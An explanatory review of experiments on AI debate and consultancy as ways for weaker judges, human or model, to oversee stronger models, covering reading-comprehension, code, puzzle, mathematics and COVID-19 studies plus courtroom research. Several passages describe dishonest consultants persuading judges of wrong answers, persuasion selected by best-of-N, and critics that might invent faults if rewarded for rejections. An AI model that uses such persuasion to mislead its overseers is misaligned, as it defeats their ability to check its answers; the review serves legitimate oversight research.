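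In the largest group of questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the extracts, and 71.7% with the extracts and arguments. Accuracy followed the same order in the two smaller groups, so the extracts helped and the arguments added nothing. Judges who said in a survey afterwards that they had read the extracts were more accurate than those who said they hadn't, but reading the arguments made no significant difference. Judges also slightly favoured the longer argument, with every ten extra words raising the chance that they would choose its answer by about 1.2 percentage points. But the arguments for right answers were no longer than those for wrong ones.

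The writers had worked separately, so none of them had responded to another's arguments. The team suspected that this was the problem, so *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a second round, in which ten writers rebutted the existing arguments. The researchers tried out 32 judges, kept the best 16, and gave them up to five minutes with the story for each judgement. Judges could also decline to answer.

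| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts only | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Extracts, arguments and rebuttals | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Extracts only, judges urged to abstain if unsure | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Extracts, arguments and rebuttals, judges urged to abstain if unsure | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

None of the differences between judges with and without arguments was statistically significant. On the questions they answered, the cautious judges were right 83% of the time either way.

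Both experiments made it hard for argument to show a benefit. The judges could search the story themselves, and even those who saw no arguments had extracts that the two sides had picked to support their cases. Those extracts already provide much of what a judge would get from a debate about a hidden text.

### Skilled debaters and a hidden story

Michael and colleagues did not let judges open the story at all, and they recruited better debaters. Their 19 participants, 12 of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. In some sessions, OpenAI's GPT-4 replaced the human debaters or consultant.

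| Who argued | Format | Sessions | Verdict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 154 | 84% |
| People | Consultancy | 96 | 74% |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% |

With human debaters, debate beat consultancy by 10 percentage points, a difference that would arise by chance about 4% of the time if the two formats were equally good. With GPT-4, the difference was not significant. GPT-4 was a weak debater because it quoted less than half as much of the story per round as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. It was also less persuasive when defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant did this, but only 60% of the time when a human consultant did.

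Judges decided more accurately after human debates than after consultancies, even though the debates revealed less of the story (3.5% on average, compared with 5.8%). The amount of text judges saw therefore doesn't explain the advantage of debate. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim becomes more credible when an informed opponent has had the chance to refute it and hasn't. A consultant has no opponent, so the judge needs more quotations.

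Their review of the wrong verdicts points more toward missing facts. In 52% of the mistakes after human consultancy, the judge had not gotten the key evidence from a dishonest consultant, evidence that an opponent would have had every reason to present. In 46% of the mistakes after debate, the honest debater had left out important evidence. Each format produced only about two dozen mistakes, but they suggest that an opponent helps largely by choosing which facts the judge sees.

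The comparison was not perfectly controlled. The researchers collected debates from February 2023 but introduced consultancy only in June, and the group of participants changed over that time. The judges also started with almost no opinion about the stories, so the experiment didn't test whether debate works on people who already hold a belief.

### More persuasive debaters

Khan and colleagues got better results from model debaters on the same kind of question. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, verdict accuracy was 76% after debate, 54% after consultancy and 48% when the judge answered directly. Human judges reached 88% after debate. These 21 judges were selected from 30 people for how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions. The main human test used only 47 questions, although the judges gave 953 verdicts on them after debates and consultancies.

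The researchers also varied how persuasive the debaters were. The strongest one wrote 16 versions of each argument and used the version that another model rated most convincing, a method called best-of-N. In a tournament, 20 debaters received Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. The expected win rate of debater 1 against debater 2 is

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)),

where E₁ and E₂ are their ratings. The strongest debater was rated 141 points above an unassisted Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model, which means it should beat Claude in about 69% of debates.

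When copies of one model debated each other, model judges were more accurate if that model was rated more persuasive. Debaters were more persuasive when defending the right answer, and this advantage grew as they became more persuasive overall. In consultancy, accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained to be honest begin as poor advocates of wrong answers, so selecting for persuasion improves their dishonest arguments most. In a debate, it also strengthens the opponent who can expose those arguments.

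This is good evidence against the simplest sceptical view, that more persuasive debaters must make verdicts less accurate. But it comes from choosing among a model's existing arguments, so it is weaker evidence about models that have learned from thousands of verdicts which arguments win. It also comes from debates in which software verified the quotations.

Those quotations mattered more than the arguments around them. In a separate test, model judges did best when debaters could show only quotations, worse when debaters could add arguments, and worst when debaters had arguments without the quotation tool. Adding arguments mainly helped the debater defending the wrong answer. Of the 16 human judges who completed a questionnaire, 13 said they relied mostly on quotations.

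Competition may still have helped, because two opposed debaters had chosen the quotations. Similarly, debaters in the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits could only choose which pixels to reveal. But debaters can choose evidence for their own sides without answering each other.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports a more direct test of whether the replies matter. In "double consultancy", the judge reads a separate case for each answer, written by advocates who don't respond to each other.

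| | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| One consultant | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Double consultancy | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate was 9 points more accurate than a single consultant on both easy and hard questions. Most of this advantage came from hearing a case for each side, which accounted for nearly all of it on easy questions (8.7 points) and more than half on hard ones (5.3 points). The debaters' replies to each other may explain the other 3.7 points on hard questions, but debates with one turn were as accurate as debates with two.

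### When the judge can see everything

Khan and colleagues chose QuALITY partly because debate had failed without an information gap between debaters and judge. When GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself, it did worse on nine of ten question sets than when it answered alone using the best of several methods. Claude 2, a weaker judge, gained nothing from debates between copies of GPT-4. A judge that can see the whole question can ignore the debate and rely on what it already knows. Debaters assigned a wrong answer often conceded or pointed out their own mistakes, partly because a false answer to a mathematics question is hard to defend.

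Kenton and colleagues tested this more widely in 2024, using 128 questions from each of nine collections. In three collections, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, as in the short-story experiments. Five others covered mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge and common misconceptions, with nothing hidden from the judge, and one had questions with images that everyone could see. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, then a leading Google model, and most of the judges were weaker models.

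When judges could not see the article, all but the weakest did better with debate than with direct answering. But all the judges did better still when the researchers gave them the article. For a judge able to read the article, the debate was an imperfect way of passing on the facts.

On the five collections with nothing hidden, the comparison with direct answering depended on the judge.

| Judge | Debate compared with direct answering |
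|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | Less accurate |
| GPT-3.5 | More accurate (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Less accurate |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if debate had no effect. A single p-value of 0.037 among four judges is weak evidence. Debate also made no significant difference on the questions with images, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge.

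Kenton and colleagues think judges might do better with practice, and they suggest training judges on debates before drawing conclusions. Developers train and test models on answering questions directly, so models have less experience judging an argument between two others. The same experiments also give weaker support to Khan and colleagues' finding that more persuasive debaters produce more accurate verdicts. They still tended to, but the effect was small, and it was less clear when nothing was hidden from the judge.

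### Is consultancy a fair comparison?

Debate beat consultancy in all nine collections. Kenton and colleagues give this result little weight, because their consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always believed it would therefore have scored 50%. If the consultant, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had been free to choose its answer, that judge would have scored 84% on the five collections with nothing hidden, because the model would have chosen correctly that often.

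In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) argues that developers can let an untrusted model choose which answer to defend, as long as they train it to produce the most convincing answers and justifications it can. If true answers are easier to defend convincingly, this training favors them. Anyone proposing debate should therefore show that it beats this simpler procedure.

Khan, first author of the 2024 debate study, replied that non-expert judges would struggle to tell truth from lies in any form of consultancy. For example, he could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a judge who heard only one might accept it. In a debate, the judge has to choose between the two, and Khan thinks this comparison accounts for most of debate's advantage.

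Kenton and colleagues compared open consultancy with open debate by selecting the consultancies and debates in which a model defended the answer it would have given itself. Judges tended to believe an open consultant whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, they were somewhat less likely to accept a right answer but much more likely to reject a wrong one. Total accuracy can stay almost unchanged as a result, as in the following invented example, where a model gives 84 right answers and 16 wrong ones.

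| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open consultancy | 80 of 84 | 2 of 16 | 82 |
| Open debate | 72 of 84 | 9 of 16 | 81 |

Someone who only wants answers would gain nothing from these debates, but a developer using the verdicts as rewards might prefer them, because the judge would reward 7 wrong answers instead of 14. In the actual results, open consultancy was more accurate than debate when the article was hidden. On the other questions, the two formats were about equally accurate for the strongest judge, while weaker judges did better with open consultancy.

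In a comment on the work by Kenton and colleagues, Roger wrote that he wasn't surprised open consultancy did badly when the consultant believed something false. He sees open consultancy as a way to extract what a model believes, and doesn't expect it to catch the model's mistakes. Assigned consultancy is still useful for studying what happens when an expert lies. But better results than assigned consultancy can't show that debate is worth using, since a model forced to lie on half of all questions is much less useful than the one a developer would otherwise consult.

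### A critic for code and puzzles

The best evidence that argument can help without an information gap comes from Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, published in May 2026. The judge sees a problem and a proposed solution and decides whether the solution is correct. The paper compares debate with open consultancy, so the proposer defends its own solution in both formats. In debate, a critic also assesses the solution and may agree with the proposer.

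The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test where the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. The researchers used five pairings of stronger debaters with a weaker judge from the same model family. Two pairings used Alibaba's Qwen, and one each used Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude Opus and OpenAI's gpt-oss. The B in a model's name stands for billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model.

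| Debaters / judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain of debate over consultancy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 | 10.5 to 17.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 | 6.1 to 22.7 |
| Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 | 6.2 to 25.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 | −0.9 to 3.7 |
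| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 | −3.4 to 3.1 |

Three pairings gained 14 to 16 points. With a simpler judge prompt, the first pairing's gain fell to 7.3 points, which the researchers consider the more reliable estimate. For the last two pairings, the experiment could have missed a gain smaller than about 3 to 5 points.

The gains are in macro-F1, a score that stops a judge from doing well by approving everything. For correct solutions,

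F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses),

where a hit is a correct solution that the judge approves, a false alarm is an incorrect one that it approves, and a miss is a correct one that it rejects. The researchers calculate the same score for spotting incorrect solutions and average the two. A judge who approves all of 100 programs when 80 are correct scores only 0.44. One who rejects 10 of the 20 incorrect programs, and 5 of the correct ones by mistake, scores 0.74, although its accuracy is only 5 points higher.

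Julian Michael, first author of the 2023 study with human debaters, objected that macro-F1 favours judges who divide their verdicts more evenly, whether or not they know anything. Suppose half of all solutions are correct and two judges guess at random. A judge who approves half of them scores 0.50, while a judge who approves 90% scores about 0.40, although both are right half the time. Consultancy makes judges more likely to approve, so it could score lower on this measure even if it doesn't make them worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

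*When does debate help a weak judge?*, the researchers' later account of their experiments, responds to Michael's objection with further calculations in its discussion of Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026). In the first pairing, the judge approved 79.0% of programs after debate and 86.4% after consultancy. Random judges with those approval rates would differ by only 1.1 points, far less than the 14 points measured. Debate also scored higher than consultancy on Youden's J, the share of correct solutions that a judge approves minus the share of incorrect ones that it approves. Random guessing scores zero on this measure at any approval rate. In plain accuracy, the three successful pairings gained between 7.6 and 10.9 points. Michael's objection therefore explains little of the result, though the headline figures look larger than the gains in accuracy.

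He also objected that a critic who may agree isn't a real opponent, and that the procedure resembles assisted grading more than adversarial debate. The researchers accept that it isn't adversarial. The experiment shows what independent criticism can add, but provides less evidence about debates in which both sides are determined to win.

### When a judge can use criticism

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for debate to help. The critic must be better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution. The judge must also check the criticism for itself.

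The gap between debater and judge in solving the problems did not predict which pairings would benefit from debate. On code, the large Qwen model solved 8.5 percentage points more problems than its judge, and the large gpt-oss model solved 8.7 points more than its own, but only the Qwen judge gained from debate. Every debater model was better at assessing solutions than at writing them, including the two whose judges gained nothing, so that did not predict the benefit either. In those two pairings, the critic assessed solutions about as well as the judge did alone, so its critiques could add little to the judge's own assessment.

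To study the second condition, the researchers reviewed samples of correct verdicts and recorded whether the judge had worked through the problem itself. In the three successful pairings, judges worked through the problem in 91% to 100% of the verdicts reviewed after debate. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of the verdicts reviewed after consultancy but only 31% after debate. For the smallest Qwen judge, the share fell from 67% after consultancy to 53% after debate. Once these two judges had a critic's opinion, they tended to summarise it as testimony.

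On code, for example, a useful critic might give an input for which the program prints the wrong output. A judge that traces the program with that input can see the failure, even if it would not have thought of the input itself. The successful Qwen judge was 35 percentage points less likely to approve an incorrect program when it saw the critic's first statement than when it saw only the program, and about 2 points more likely to approve a correct one. The Opus judge instead tended to reject correct puzzle solutions, and the critic made it 33 points more likely to accept them.

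The critic's advantage matters less when the judge is stronger. The researchers reused the transcripts from the first pairing and replaced the judge with the large model that had debated. They tested both judges with the original prompt and with a simpler one that dropped several instructions, including one to treat the proposer's defence as biased.

| Judge | Prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Gain |
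|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 69.2 | 83.3 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 77.4 | 84.7 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 80.5 | 83.7 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 82.0 | 83.9 | 1.9 |

The scores are macro-F1 multiplied by 100. The last gain is not statistically significant. The score after debate barely changed, while the score after consultancy rose by almost 13 points. In every successful pairing, the judge's score after debate was within 3 points of the critic's. Debate seems to have raised the judge to roughly the critic's level, so a judge already near that level had little to gain.

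Another possible explanation, which the researchers raise, is that the judge mostly copies the critic. In the later account, the successful Qwen judge reached the right verdict about 88% of the time when the critic was right but 47% of the time when the critic was wrong. The critic probably makes its mistakes on harder problems, so this gap doesn't prove copying. But a judge that had checked the criticism thoroughly should have caught more of those mistakes. None of the formats showed the judge the critic's opinion without its reasons. That comparison would help show whether the judge was persuaded by the evidence or simply trusted a better-informed critic.

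A judge who copies a good critic still reaches accurate verdicts. The critics in these experiments seldom invented faults and erred mostly by approving incorrect solutions. A critic rewarded in training whenever the judge rejects a solution might invent faults more often, and a judge who relied on it would then be easy to mislead.

The two conditions are also hard to separate with only five pairings, because both held in the three successful pairings and neither held in the other two. Either one might explain the whole pattern. The successful pairings also contained the most capable models, and every critic came from the same family as its judge. The researchers describe their explanation as a hypothesis. Kenton and colleagues' results complicate it further, because asking their judges to reason step by step before deciding either made no difference or reduced accuracy. They suspect that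 weak judges, when reasoning this way, ignored better reasoning from the debaters. A judge may need to be fairly capable before its own checking is more useful than the critic's opinion.

### Why one critique was nearly enough

Elasky and colleagues showed the judge only the solution and the critic's first statement, without the rest of the debate. In the three successful pairings, this worked as well as a full debate, and the judge gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. On code, the first pairing scored 84.6 with the first statement alone and 83.3 with the full debate.

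This is probably because the first critique already contained what the judge could use. If the critique gives an input that breaks the program, no defence can make the program work. If the critic finds no fault, the proposer has nothing to answer. If the judge won't check the criticism, two more speeches only give it more to summarise. A second consultant isn't a substitute for the critic either. On code, adding one that defended its own solution didn't significantly help the first pairing and worsened the smallest judge's score by 5.6 points.

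This agrees with the earlier experiments. Kenton and colleagues found that cutting debates from three rounds to one had no significant effect, and Khan and colleagues' model judges did best after one or two rounds. Letting judges question the debaters didn't help either. Michael and colleagues' human judges are a partial exception, since a quarter of their mistakes after debate came when the judges ended the debate after one round, before either side could rebut the other.

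In theory, later rounds let the debaters narrow a long argument to one small point, but a failing test for a program is already a small point. In the lease dispute, the judge needed the second round because the amendment answered an objection from the first. Rebuttals might help with questions like that, but these experiments don't show that they do. They also don't show whether rebuttals help when models learn from the verdicts.

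### Faulty answer keys and mathematics

A critic can also make verdicts look less accurate by finding mistakes in the experiment. In earlier work by the same researchers on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, judges approved 90% of failing programs after debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the program. The researchers traced the problem to the tasks. One task asked for a series of dates that included both the first and last day, so 1 to 10 January should give ten dates, but its automatic test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten and the judge approved them, but the verdicts counted as wrong because the programs failed the test. An automated review found possible faults in 57% of the tasks.

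The May paper left out mathematics for a related reason. A marker who compares only final answers can't tell whether the reasoning is sound. In one trial debate, the final answer was right, but the critic had accepted a crucial step without verifying it. But in June, after improving some of the answer keys, the researchers added results from three collections of hard competition problems. The table gives macro-F1 multiplied by 100 for all eight combinations of models and tasks.

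| Debaters / judge | Task | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | Puzzles | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | Puzzles | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | Code | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | Code | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
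| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | Mathematics | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | Mathematics | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

Elasky and colleagues count five successes for debate, including one with gpt-oss as the judge on mathematics, where debate beat consultancy by 6.4 points. But gpt-oss did slightly better when it saw only the solution than when it saw a debate. Consultancy had made it do worse, because hearing the proposer defend its work led it to approve more wrong answers, and debate mostly reversed that effect. The smallest judge did 5 points worse on mathematics with a full debate than with the solution alone.

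Full debate improved the score by 15 to 19 points over the solution alone in three of the eight combinations, and by about 5 points in a fourth. In the other four, it made almost no difference or lowered the score. All four improvements came from the three pairings of more capable models. A single independent critique produced nearly all of the benefit.

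## Do judges become more accurate or only more confident?

Judges usually have an opinion before they hear an argument, and the argument can strengthen a mistaken opinion as easily as correct it. Two debate experiments, one on claims about COVID-19 and one by Carro and colleagues (2026), recorded human judges' answers before and after the argument. In both, debate made judges more accurate, but consultancy did not. When people checked a single model's answers on their own, they grew more confident even in its wrong answers and ended up no more accurate than the model. Most of the other evidence, including the classic courtroom experiments, can't separate accuracy from confidence or acceptance.

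### Opposing advocates and a biased judge

In *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decisionmaking* (1972), Thibaut, Walker and Lind tested whether opposing advocates make a decision-maker less biased by her own expectations. College students judged whether a man had acted in lawful self-defence when he used force against someone who attacked him in a tavern brawl. Everyone heard the same 50 short statements of fact, 25 suggesting that the force was justified and 25 that it wasn't. Beforehand, the researchers led half of the students to expect guilt by reading them a series of similar cases, most of which had involved unlawful force.

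In the adversarial version, a prosecutor read out the 25 damaging statements and a defence lawyer read out the 25 favourable ones. One person read out all 50 in the "inquisitorial" version, which was loosely modelled on continental European courts, where the judge leads the questioning. The format made no significant difference to students who did not expect guilt. Students who did expect it convicted more often when one person presented everything, and the difference was largest halfway through, when they had heard only the damaging statements. Diamond and Zeisel, who reviewed this work in 1977, suggested that people expect an advocate to be biased and discount what he says, but listen less critically to a presenter who seems neutral.

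This is evidence that opposing advocates can weaken a bias. In *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* (1975), the legal scholar Damaska pointed out that it does not show they make verdicts more accurate. The case had no correct verdict to compare the students' decisions with, so those who resisted their bias may have been no more accurate than those who followed it.

Damaska also distinguished between reducing false convictions and reducing errors of all kinds. Suppose 70 of 100 defendants are guilty and a biased judge convicts everyone. She is right 70 times and convicts 30 innocent people. After hearing opposing advocates, she acquits 25 of the innocent defendants but also 30 of the guilty ones. She now convicts only 5 innocent people, which most people would call fairer, but her correct verdicts fall from 70 to 65.

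Damaska's other objection matters more for AI debate, where the judge has to work out which statements to believe. The students apparently had to assume that every statement of fact they received was true, so their job was to apply a legal standard to agreed facts. He thought this was closer to hearing closing speeches than to weighing evidence.

Advocates also affect which facts reach the judge. In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973), 104 first-year law students acted as lawyers in a similar case. They could buy facts about it, at a rising price, and then chose which ones to pass on. Half earned more if their client won, and the rest were told to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. The partisan lawyers passed on almost nothing that hurt their clients, while the neutral ones passed on roughly the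 same mix of facts they had found.

Partisan lawyers searched harder than neutral ones only when the evidence was against them. When only a quarter of the facts favoured their side, they bought about 26 facts on average, compared with 20 for neutral lawyers. This supports the economists' argument that an advocate with a stake in the result will keep looking, but the extra effort can mislead the judge. When two partisans faced each other, the one with the weak case bought 27.5 facts on average and the one with the strong case bought 17. If each had passed on only the helpful facts, the judge would have heard about 7 for the weak side and 13 for the strong side. The weak side would have appeared to have 35% of the evidence instead of its true 25%. If both had bought the same number of facts, their one-sided selections would together have shown the judge the true proportions.

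### Why adversarial hearings feel fair

Thibaut and Walker's 1975 book *Procedural Justice* brought these experiments together with others on how people feel about a hearing. In one, students played people accused of illegal business espionage. The researchers led some to believe they were guilty and others innocent, gave them an adversarial or inquisitorial trial, and announced a verdict. Both the accused and observers preferred the adversarial trial. Students in the United States, England, France and Germany also chose an adversarial hearing over several alternatives, although French and German courts work differently.

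Thibaut and Walker attributed this preference to what they called process control, which Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, describes as control over the information the decision rests on rather than over the decision itself. An adversarial court leaves the verdict to the judge but lets the parties gather and present their own evidence. People who can put their case in their own way tend to think the dispute was resolved fairly.

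Another experiment in the book separated three features of adversarial hearings: having two lawyers instead of one, having each lawyer take the client's side, and letting the client choose the lawyer. According to Diamond and Zeisel, each feature raised the parties' satisfaction by the same amount, but only having two lawyers raised observers' satisfaction.

AI debate gives the people affected by a verdict very little process control. In the lease dispute, the tenant neither chose model A nor decided what it would quote. The reaction of observers is more relevant, because someone who reads the transcript may accept the verdict more readily just because two opposed advocates argued the case. That acceptance would make the verdict easier to defend but no more likely to be right.

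The preference is also less universal than the 1975 results suggest. Sevier cites a later comparison in which Americans found the adversarial system fairer and Dutch participants the inquisitorial one. Diamond and Zeisel doubted that students could stand in for the general public and objected that the laboratory procedures differed from one another more than real courts do. In continental Europe, too, lawyers for each side oppose each other and may question witnesses once the judge has finished.

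In a 1978 theory, Thibaut and Walker recommended adversarial hearings for disputes in which one side's gain is the other's loss and the main goal is a fair division. For questions of fact in which everyone benefits from the right answer, with science as their model, they recommended an investigator who controls the inquiry. They would therefore probably have given most of the questions in AI debate experiments to a neutral investigator. Sevier found that the public makes a similar distinction, associating inquisitorial procedures with factual accuracy and adversarial ones with a fair process. But he studied people's beliefs and did not measure how often each procedure gets the facts right.

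### Judges with views about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on people with strong opinions. They selected 68 American judges from 650 candidates. Half held mainstream scientific views about COVID-19 and half were sceptical of those views. The judges had to decide whether claims were true or false, using 121 claims that experts had already checked against scientific papers. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks.

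Each judge first gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. She then either read a debate between two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o or consulted a single copy that defended an assigned answer, which was correct about half the time. Both formats had three rounds, and she could ask questions. The models had reference sources to cite. Afterwards, she answered again and wrote a justification. The researchers analysed 448 sessions of each format.

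Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy, so it ended 10 points higher with debate. The table groups the results by the judges' beliefs. Its last two columns give session counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Judges' beliefs | Format | Right before | Right after | Errors corrected | Right answers overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
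| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% | 36 | 20 |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% | 35 | 52 |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% | 38 | 23 |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% | 44 | 33 |

Rahman and colleagues report that mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, while sceptical judges were 4.7 points more accurate. Both groups gained about 7 points from debate compared with their first answers. The 15.2-point difference is so large mainly because mainstream judges became 7.5 points less accurate after consultancy. The 4.7-point difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.2), and neither is the evidence that debate's advantage depended on what judges believed (p = 0.13).

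Debate had the advantage over consultancy because it overturned fewer right answers, 43 compared with 85. It corrected 74 errors and consultancy corrected 79, so hearing both sides didn't help judges discover that they were wrong. In 71 of the 85 cases where consultancy overturned a right answer, the consultant was arguing for the false one. In a debate, an opponent would have defended the judge's original answer, and apparently this was often enough to stop her from abandoning it.

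This also means the comparison depends heavily on how often the consultant has to defend a false answer. Judges were right 84% of the time when the consultant defended the true answer and 37% of the time when it defended the false one. If they had responded the same way to a consultant that chose its own side, consultancy would have matched debate as long as the consultant chose correctly about 70% of the time. The experiment therefore doesn't show that debate would beat the open consultancy that Roger recommends.

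The 7-point gain over the judges' first answers is better evidence, since it doesn't depend on the consultant. Some of the gain may have come from extra time to think about the claim, as sessions lasted 11 minutes on average. The debaters also cited sources that the judges had not read, so learning new facts could explain part of it.

Debate was less successful with judges who were sure of a wrong answer. Judges whose initial confidence was below 40 corrected 62% of their errors, compared with 33% for those who began above 70. Consultancy corrected 42% of the confident errors, but the difference from debate could easily be due to chance. The two belief groups are a weaker test of stubborn error than they might seem, because sceptical judges started out almost as accurate as mainstream ones.

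Confidence also followed accuracy more closely after debate. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average over all verdicts of

(confidence − result)²,

where confidence runs from 0 to 1 and the result is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who reported 50% confidence every time would score 0.25, so judges who had heard a consultant did worse than if they had admitted to knowing nothing. Even the score after debate is poor. A judge who was right 70% of the time and always reported 70% confidence would score 0.21, which is better than the real judges managed by varying their confidence from one claim to the next.

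Debate raised accuracy overall, but judges were overconfident in both debate and consultancy, especially when they were more than 80% sure. Mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after a session became about 10 points more confident after a debate and about 20 points more confident after a consultancy.

The researchers repeated the test with model judges, including GPT-4o judges instructed to imitate the human participants' backgrounds and beliefs. These judges gave the correct verdict after 78.5% of debates when the debaters knew whom the judge was imitating, compared with 69.8% for GPT-4o without such instructions. But after debates they gave the same verdict as the human judge only 66% of the time, while ordinary GPT-4o did so 68% of the time. They may be useful judges, but their results are a poor guide to what people with those beliefs would decide. Rahman and colleagues tested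 claims about climate change only with model judges, so their evidence about people comes entirely from claims about COVID-19.

### Trusting a model that is usually right

A judge with no opinion about a question may still strongly believe that the model answering it is probably right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, argue that this belief can make oversight look more successful than it is. They reanalysed a well-known 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people answered multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's help. The people and the chatbot did better together than either did alone, and Bowman's team suggested that careful questioning of the model contributed to this.

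Recchia and colleagues found a different pattern in the transcripts. On questions of general and specialist knowledge, people sent the chatbot an average of 4.5 messages when they got the answer right and 5.6 when they got it wrong. They were most accurate when they sent none. Harder questions probably led to longer conversations, so the messages themselves may not have caused the errors. But the pattern fits a simple strategy of giving your own answer when you know it and otherwise accepting the model's.

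This strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone without anyone evaluating an argument. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions and guesses among four options on the rest, and so gets about 55 right. A model gets 65 right, spread evenly over the questions she knows and the ones she doesn't. If she answers her 40 and copies the model on the other 60, she gets 40 + 39 = 79 right. If the model were instead right 95% of the time, she would get 97 right, but she would accept the 3 wrong answers because she can't catch a mistake on a question she doesn't understand. Her knowledge also adds less as the model gets better.

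The transcripts for reading-comprehension questions showed no such pattern. People couldn't have relied on what they already knew for these questions, which were about stories they hadn't had time to read in full.

In a preliminary experiment, the researchers gave 192 people difficult two-choice questions and let them talk freely to GPT-3.5. Half also saw the model's arguments for each answer, a debate with one turn per side. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who saw the arguments were right 73% of the time. Those who didn't were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model. The researchers concluded that the arguments gave no overall advantage. With only four questions per person, a small benefit would have been hard to detect.

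Their main experiment is the clearest case of confidence rising without better oversight, though it involved no debate. They hired 106 British freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions over several weeks, on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants estimated the probability of each answer, saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and gave a new estimate. They then spent about 20 minutes looking for evidence online before giving a final estimate. Participants knew that GPT-4 was right most of the time but not always. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their checking.

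People with the list were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%, which is not a significant difference. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. The odds participants gave to the correct answer roughly tripled from their first estimate to their last, so they had learned something. But after about 20 minutes of research on each question, they were no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer GPT-4 gave.

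The research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers when those answers were right and, to a lesser extent, when they were wrong. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model and took this as support. One wrote that the only possible conclusion was that the AI was correct.

Someone who searches for errors in an answer and finds none can reasonably become more confident in it. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right and a search exposes 10 of the 25 wrong ones. Confidence in each of the remaining 90 answers should then rise from 75% to 83%, even though 15 of them are wrong. Confidence in the 10 exposed answers should fall to zero, so average confidence in all 25 wrong answers should fall from 75% to 50%. The participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose instead, which suggests that they gave too much weight to finding nothing or misread what they found.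 However, GPT-4 had answered only 12 of the 48 questions wrongly, so a few with especially misleading sources could have had a large effect on that average.

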